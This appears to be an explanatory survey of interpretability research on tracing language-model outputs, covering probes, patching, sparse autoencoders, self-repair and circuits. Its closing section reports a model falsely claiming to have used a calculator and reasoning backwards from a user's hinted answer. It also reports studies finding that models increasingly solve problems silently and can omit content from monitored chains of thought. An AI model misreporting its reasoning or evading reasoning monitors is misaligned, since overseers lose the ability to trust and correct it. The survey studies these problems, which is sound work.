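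Results from one model may not carry over to another. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), Huang, Kwak and An trained linear probes to detect which ethical theories a reasoning step drew on. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama 3.3 70B, but at layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5 72B. Steering strengthened the link between keeping to one theory and answering correctly in Qwen, but removed it in Llama.

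### A bias in judging intentions

People are more likely to say that someone caused a side effect intentionally if the effect was harmful, even when the person's attitude was the same. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tried to find which layers produce it in three models.

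In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and doesn't care. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he killed them intentionally. The researchers used 40 scenarios with harmful side effects and 40 with good ones, and collected 283 ratings for each. The table shows the average rating for harmful effects minus the average for good ones.

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and patched |
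|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study, 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios had a gap of 3.15. Comparing the first two columns suggests that fine-tuning introduced the bias or made it much stronger. But as in Cheung and colleagues' comparison, a small bias in a pretrained model could just reflect near-random answers.

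For the last column, Raimondi and colleagues ran each scenario through both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the pretrained model's, then let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the computation. They repeated this for every layer, and the table gives the smallest gap they found.

The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the bias is located in particular layers in the middle and later parts of the models. Each layer adds to what it receives, so the activation after layer 15 includes what all of the first 15 layers added. Replacing it with the pretrained model's activation in effect creates a model that is pretrained for its first 15 layers and fine-tuned for the rest. If the gap disappears, the later layers don't produce it on their own, but any of the first 15 could have contributed to it.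 Testing a single layer would require replacing only what that layer adds.

A gap of zero could also mean that the patched model gives similar ratings to everything. To check for wider damage, the researchers ran four standard tests and found that average scores fell by about 1 percentage point or less for Llama and Mistral and 1.5 points for Gemma. Mistral's scores on individual tests changed more. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 53.4% to 59.3%. The pretrained model scored 42.6% and 59.5% on the same tests, so the patch removed the bias but also moved Mistral most of the way back to its pretrained state.

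### Active neurons and the setting of a dilemma

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines which neurons were most active on 54 moral prompts, including 31 versions of the trolley dilemma in two controlled sets. A tool from the research organisation Transluce supplied an AI-written description of what each neuron responds to. The researchers counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness".

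About 5% of the neurons kept were ethics-related in every group of prompts. The most active ethics-related neuron typically ranked third in activity among the neurons in the two trolley sets, compared with ninth in the other prompts. Many of the most prominent neuron descriptions reflected the setting or a stray word. For example, the word "rank" in a question about moral values coincided with descriptions about mathematics. Changing how the trolley is diverted, such as by a lever or a laser, reordered the eight most active neurons somewhat more than changing who was on the tracks.

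Dasdan and colleagues propose that models may fall into a "vocabulary trap", in which incidental wording activates features for another subject, and those features change the verdict. Their exploratory audit doesn't test this. They didn't alter any neurons, had no non-moral prompts to compare with the 5%, and kept only one response per prompt. Two prompts that were identical except for spacing shared only six of their ten most active neurons, so some of the differences between trolley versions may be noise. The activity scores cover the model's response as well as the prompt, so an ethics-related neuron may have been active only because the answer discussed ethics.

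The researchers point out that the 5% figure doesn't mean ethics plays a small part in the verdicts. A good judgment about a medical dilemma depends on medical knowledge, so neurons for medicine may carry morally relevant information. One could test for a vocabulary trap by rewording a dilemma without changing its moral content and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, one could then suppress the neurons that the new wording activated and see whether the original verdict returns.

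### The cause of a judgment and its justification

Suppose researchers traced a model's judgment that lying is wrong to a collection of sermons in its training data, and identified the attention heads that led it to output the word "wrong". They would know why the model produced the judgment, but not whether lying is wrong. That depends on reasons, such as how a lie affects the person who believes it, and those reasons are equally good wherever the model learned the judgment.

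Whether a model copied a moral judgment or abstracted it from many texts doesn't determine whether the judgment is right. A copied passage may contain a sound argument, and a general rule learned from thousands of texts may be a prejudice. Farid and colleagues warn that none of their question sets is an authoritative account of a community's morality, and Yu and colleagues say that their results aren't claims about what is "correct" morality.

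Whether the Knobe effect is a mistake, for example, depends on what "intentional" means, even though Raimondi and colleagues call it a bias and fine-tuning probably strengthened it. A higher rating for harmful effects may be appropriate if calling an act intentional is partly a way of blaming someone, but it is an error if the word describes only the person's state of mind. Patching layers can't show which meaning is right.

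Knowing the cause can, however, show that a verdict is no evidence either way. A verdict $V$ that an act is wrong should change someone's mind only if the model is more likely to give it when the act really is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid V)}{P(\text{not wrong} \mid V)} = \frac{P(V \mid \text{wrong})}{P(V \mid \text{not wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{not wrong})}$$

Suppose a model condemns 80% of wrong acts and 20% of acceptable ones. The first fraction on the right is then 4, so if the model condemns an act, a user who was undecided should now think the act 80% likely to be wrong. Now suppose the model always picks option (B), and "wrong" is equally likely to be option (A) or (B) whatever the act. The model then condemns half of the wrong acts and half of the acceptable ones, so the fraction is 1 and its verdict gives the user no reason to change their estimate.

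Deciding which cues are irrelevant requires a moral judgment. An option's letter is clearly irrelevant, but the language of a question is a less clear case because it may indicate which customs apply. Whether refusing food is rude can depend on where one is, so a model might reasonably answer differently in Hindi and in English. It is much harder to see why language should affect whether one may kill one person to save five. Dasdan and colleagues accept that some of their changes to the trolley's mechanism may matter morally, so a different verdict wouldn't necessarily be a fault.

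Tracing can also suggest irrelevant cues that nobody had thought to test. Liga and colleagues tried 58 further pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question. Without the word "morally", the ten heads in each model carried the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about prudence or manners. The heads may register that something bad has happened to someone, whether or not anyone did wrong. A model that relied on them too heavily would correctly condemn most cruelty but might also blame people for accidents. One could check this by describing the same injury once as an accident and once as deliberate, and comparing the model's verdicts with and without those heads.

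## What prevents a complete account

Some obstacles to tracing are specific to one method, such as the approximations in influence functions or the false details in an autoencoder's explanations. Others would remain even if every method worked as intended. The most basic is lack of access, because someone who wants to trace a commercial chatbot's answer usually has only the answer.

### Who can run which test

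Outsiders can only send prompts to Claude and ChatGPT and read the outputs. Meta, Google and Alibaba have published the weights of many Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but not the training text. Anyone can download both the weights and the training text of OLMo and Pythia.

| Method | What it needs | Closed model | Published weights | Published weights and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Outputs | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
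| Patching, steering, attribution graphs | Weights | Developer | Anyone | Anyone |
| Searching for matching text | Training data | Developer | Developer | Anyone |
| Influence functions | Weights and training data | Developer | Developer | Anyone |
| Deleting examples and retraining | Training data and a lot of computing power | Developer | Developer | Anyone who can afford it |

Retraining gives the best evidence that particular data caused an answer, but it is the test that the fewest people can run. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) says attribution to training data is "still largely unsolved", partly because commercial services don't disclose what they trained on. The paper also points out that the right method depends on the purpose. Matching text may be enough to credit the source of a fact, but it can't credit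 the source of a writing style.

Even when a model's weights are published, researchers also need a trained autoencoder or transcoder to examine its features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists public sets of autoencoders for Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, and the main ones for models above 10 billion parameters are all for Gemma. This helps explain why researchers keep studying the same few models.

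Researchers can study open models and apply some of the results to closed ones. The same survey finds reasonable support for the claim that different models develop similar attention patterns and circuits. Evidence that their internal representations converge on the same form is weaker, and recent studies have found it fragile. Claude therefore probably contains induction heads, but tracing an answer from OLMo doesn't show which features or documents produced the same answer from Claude.

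### Models built to be traceable

Developers could also make tracing part of the model, as DEBUGLM did with its dataset tags. Ley and Adebayo (2025), in *PRISM*, changed the last layer instead. An ordinary model turns its final activation into logits by multiplying it by a large matrix, $W$. PRISM first compares the activation with a list of learned directions called prototypes, 16,384 of them in the largest model, and keeps the few that are most similar. The logits are then

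$$\ell = W r + \sum_i \alpha_i\, W p_i$$

where $p_i$ is a prototype, $\alpha_i$ is its similarity to the activation, and $r$ is whatever the prototypes leave over. If "Austin" had a logit of 5, for example, 3 points might come from a prototype for text about US states, 1.5 from one for place names, and 0.5 from the remainder.

During training, a penalty pulls each prototype towards activations from training text, and pulls those activations towards the prototypes. Afterwards, a program lists the training snippets closest to each prototype. Tracing a token to these snippets then requires only the run that produced the token, without gradients or a search.

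Ley and Adebayo trained PRISM and ordinary models on the same 10 billion tokens. At about 1.6 billion parameters, PRISM's loss was 2.837 and the ordinary model's was 2.724. Because loss is a logarithm, this difference means that PRISM gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. The gap is therefore larger than it sounds when Ley and Adebayo describe PRISM as staying within 5% of the ordinary model. PRISM averaged 44.7% accuracy on eight standard tests, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model, and took less than 2% longer to train. An ordinary model half the size had a lower loss than PRISM, at 2.784, but did slightly worse on the tests.

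The sum in the formula is exact, unlike the result of any influence function, but it describes only the last step. If the model got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, it did so in earlier layers, which are as hard to interpret in PRISM as in any other model. Many traces would also be uninformative, because about 55% of the prototypes concern parts of words or grammar. As with OLMoTrace's matches, the model didn't necessarily learn its answer from a similar snippet. Ley and Adebayo show that strengthening a prototype changes the generated text, but they don't report retraining a model without the snippets.

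### Several explanations that all fit

Full access to the weights doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Suppose a network uses four neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network adds the "at least one", "only first" and "only second" neurons, subtracts the "both" neuron, and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5.

| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only first | Only second | Total |
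|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we delete the last two neurons, each total of 2 becomes 1 and every answer is still right. We would then conclude that the network checks for at least one input and rules out both. If we delete the first two instead, every answer is also still right, but we would conclude that the network checks for each input without the other. Researchers often accept part of a network as the circuit behind a behaviour if it reproduces the behaviour on its own. Both halves pass that test, although they work through different steps and the intact network uses both halves.

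Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR that was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations of its output. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 different circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations.

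A neuron can have many logical interpretations because its activation isn't limited to 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its activation equals the number that are on. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two ways of computing XOR and looking for places in the network where swapping activations had exactly the effect that each one predicted. This demanding test is similar to the state swap in the Dallas experiment. Both ways passed it, with 159 matches in total.

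The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they use the same weights for many tasks. But the reduction levelled off after four functions. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

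Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. A developer who wants to stop a model from complying with harmful requests may likewise be satisfied with any explanation that lets them predict and control the behaviour. This reply works less well for claims about the steps the model took, such as "the model identified the state first".

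Another reply is to require that an explanation also account for the parts it leaves out. Neither half of the four-neuron network would pass, because leaving out the other half lowers the total from 2 to 1. This rule is better than choosing the simplest explanation, which often won't help because competing explanations can be equally simple, as these two halves are with two neurons each. The rule is much harder to apply to a language model, because attribution graphs leave out so much.

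The problem may also be smaller in language models than in these tiny networks. Nobody can count all the circuits in a large model, so the number of explanations for the Dallas answer is unknown. But the experiment shows that passing the usual tests doesn't prove an explanation is the only one.

### When other parts compensate

Removing half of the four-neuron network doesn't change what the other half does, but removing part of a language model can change what the remaining parts do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes whole attention layers compensating for each other when models recall facts, much as backup heads do. This compensation is called self-repair.

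Self-repair can happen without any part of the model detecting damage, because each layer reads what the earlier layers have added and can respond differently when a contribution is missing. The paper does not establish exactly what the later heads respond to. It is also unclear why training would produce self-repair, since nobody disables layers during normal use.

Suppose head A adds 2 points to the logit of the right answer. Head B normally adds 0.2, but adds 1.6 when A is missing.

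| Heads removed | Logit | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 0 |
| A | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 2.2 |

Removing one head at a time makes A look responsible for 0.6 points and B for 0.2. Together that is 0.8, although the two heads supply all 2.2. The amount of self-repair is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution. For head A, this is −0.6 − (−2), or 1.4.

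*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for every attention head in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, on a million tokens of its training text. For each head, it used only the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest, to measure repair of what the head normally does. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but removing a head usually still lowered the logit by a small amount.

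Researchers can prevent this compensation by holding the later components at the values they had in the intact run. In the example, B would then stay at 0.2, and removing A would lower the logit by the full 2 points. But this also blocks A's ordinary effects through later components, so a head that mainly passes information on would appear to do nothing. Removing heads in groups avoids that problem but requires many more experiments. A model with 128 heads has 8,128 pairs, and testing pairs may not be enough because a behaviour may have more than one backup.

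*The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether the layer that produces the effect in the intact network is responsible for the output, or the layers that compensate when it is removed. In the example, the answer came mostly from A, so A is the better explanation of where it came from, but preventing the answer would require dealing with B as well.

### Do the features belong to the model?

Training a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder always produces a list of features, whether or not the model uses them. One way to test this is to apply an autoencoder to an untrained model.

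In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model then described each feature the autoencoders learned, based on the passages that activated it. They scored each description by whether a language model could use it to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In many cases, especially in the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

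Even a random network gives the word "dog" a consistent activation, so an autoencoder can find a "dog" feature that is easy to describe. Replacing each token's embedding with fresh noise every time it occurred reduced the interpretability scores to near chance.

The features from the random networks were also simpler. They tended to respond to one or a few tokens and, unlike the trained models' features, did not become more varied in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found only small similarities between the features of a random Pythia model and those of the trained version. So autoencoders do pick up things that models have learned, but a clear description of a particular feature isn't evidence that the model learned it.

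In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders can recover features that are known to exist. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Three of four popular designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variance. Like natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations well while misidentifying what they contain.

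They also trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping part of each autoencoder random. These scored 0.87 on how well descriptions fitted their features and 0.73 on a test of making targeted edits to a model, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. One version was less random than this suggests, because its directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. That leaves room for a similarity of up to 0.6 to some other, meaningful direction. But versions whose random parts were completely fixed were also competitive, so good scores on the standard tests are too easy to get.

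The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing nothing but those weights. Only 30% of the features were shared. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

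Autoencoders have also done poorly on practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised in ways that weren't in the training data. A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. One based on about 20 features fit them, but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new disguises. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse than the original probe, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

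The team then gave research on autoencoders a lower priority, though it still found them useful for exploring data. For example, it had used them to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. In a talk at the end of the year, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's wider move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work it can test on practical tasks.

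Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a larger collection of classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say they repeatedly found promising results for autoencoders, but these disappeared once they looked hard enough for a good simple method to compare them with.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that these tests use autoencoders for the wrong task. In each test, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or control, so they could train a probe for it or ask the model. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows which concepts matter, as when Lindsey and colleagues looked for what Haiku represents while adding numbers. Most tracing is done in that situation. Their reply doesn't answer every objection, because Kantamneni and colleagues found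 that simple methods could also uncover faults in datasets. Autoencoders have also had some success with known concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that partly suppressing autoencoder features gave more precise control over single concepts than doing the same in the original model.

A second reply concerns whether a correct set of features exists. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that one does and that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from it. They prove that, if the texts are varied enough, any smaller set that describes all the activations exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ features for a single activation. No set of any size can describe them all using fewer than $K$ features each time. Similarly, someone who had only seen trees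 beside pavements might invent one word for the pair, but would then need a second word, meaning "without the pavement", to describe a tree in a field.

The proof can't show that such a set exists in real models, but it leads to testable predictions. Small autoencoders should find the most common features, and larger ones should find those and rarer ones. In two models, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,000 features had matches in autoencoders of all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. Both models were embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search, so the results may not fully apply to models that write answers.

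The 70% and 30% figures conflict less than they seem to, because Paulo and Belrose compared large autoencoders, which have room for many rare features, while the 70% refers to the features that a small autoencoder finds first. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders also did best on the most common features. So it seems reasonable to trust a feature for Texas more than one that responds to a handful of unusual passages.

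Even a common concept can be missing from an autoencoder's list of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. For example, an autoencoder might have a feature for US states that stays off whenever the Texas feature is on. A trace would then suggest that the model hadn't represented Texas as a state, when in fact the autoencoder had failed to capture that representation.

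### The model's own account

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing its computation, but the explanation it gives can differ from what the trace shows. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The attribution graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply instead described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one and then add the tens.

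The model learned to add because that helped it predict sums, and it learned to explain addition from text in which people explain how they do it. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method, so the two could differ without the model trying to deceive anyone. A graph can also be wrong, but the model's explanation reads like a textbook's and would probably have been the same whatever the weights were doing.

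Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. The model reads its own earlier tokens, so the written steps can be part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that they only sometimes were. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, in line with what it wrote. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. When a user asked for five times that cosine, rounded down, and mentioned having got 4, the graph showed the model working backwards from the 4 to a cosine of 0.8, which it then presented as a step towards the answer.

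These three examples come from one small model, so they don't show how often written reasoning is misleading. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile, even though some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. They warn that the way developers train models could cause them to lose this source of information.

The best argument for relying on a model's written reasoning is that when a model can't solve a problem without writing out its steps, at least some of those steps must contribute to the answer. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that this argument covers fewer problems than it used to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing anything down. Some changes to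 a model's design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the same trend in pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

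The clearest result comes from mathematics problems that models had to answer without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI had tested solved only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

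Given these two results, a reader can't assume that a model's written reasoning includes the decisive step. But neither result shows that models usually hide their reasoning. AISI told the models what to omit and doesn't report how often they omit things unprompted. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write an accurate account of what it does.

Researchers can test a written reasoning step the same way they test a word in the prompt, by changing it and letting the model continue. If the answer changes, it depended on that step. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the error without writing the correction down. Such unwritten correction is a form of self-repair, and it becomes more likely as models get better at reasoning without writing out the steps.
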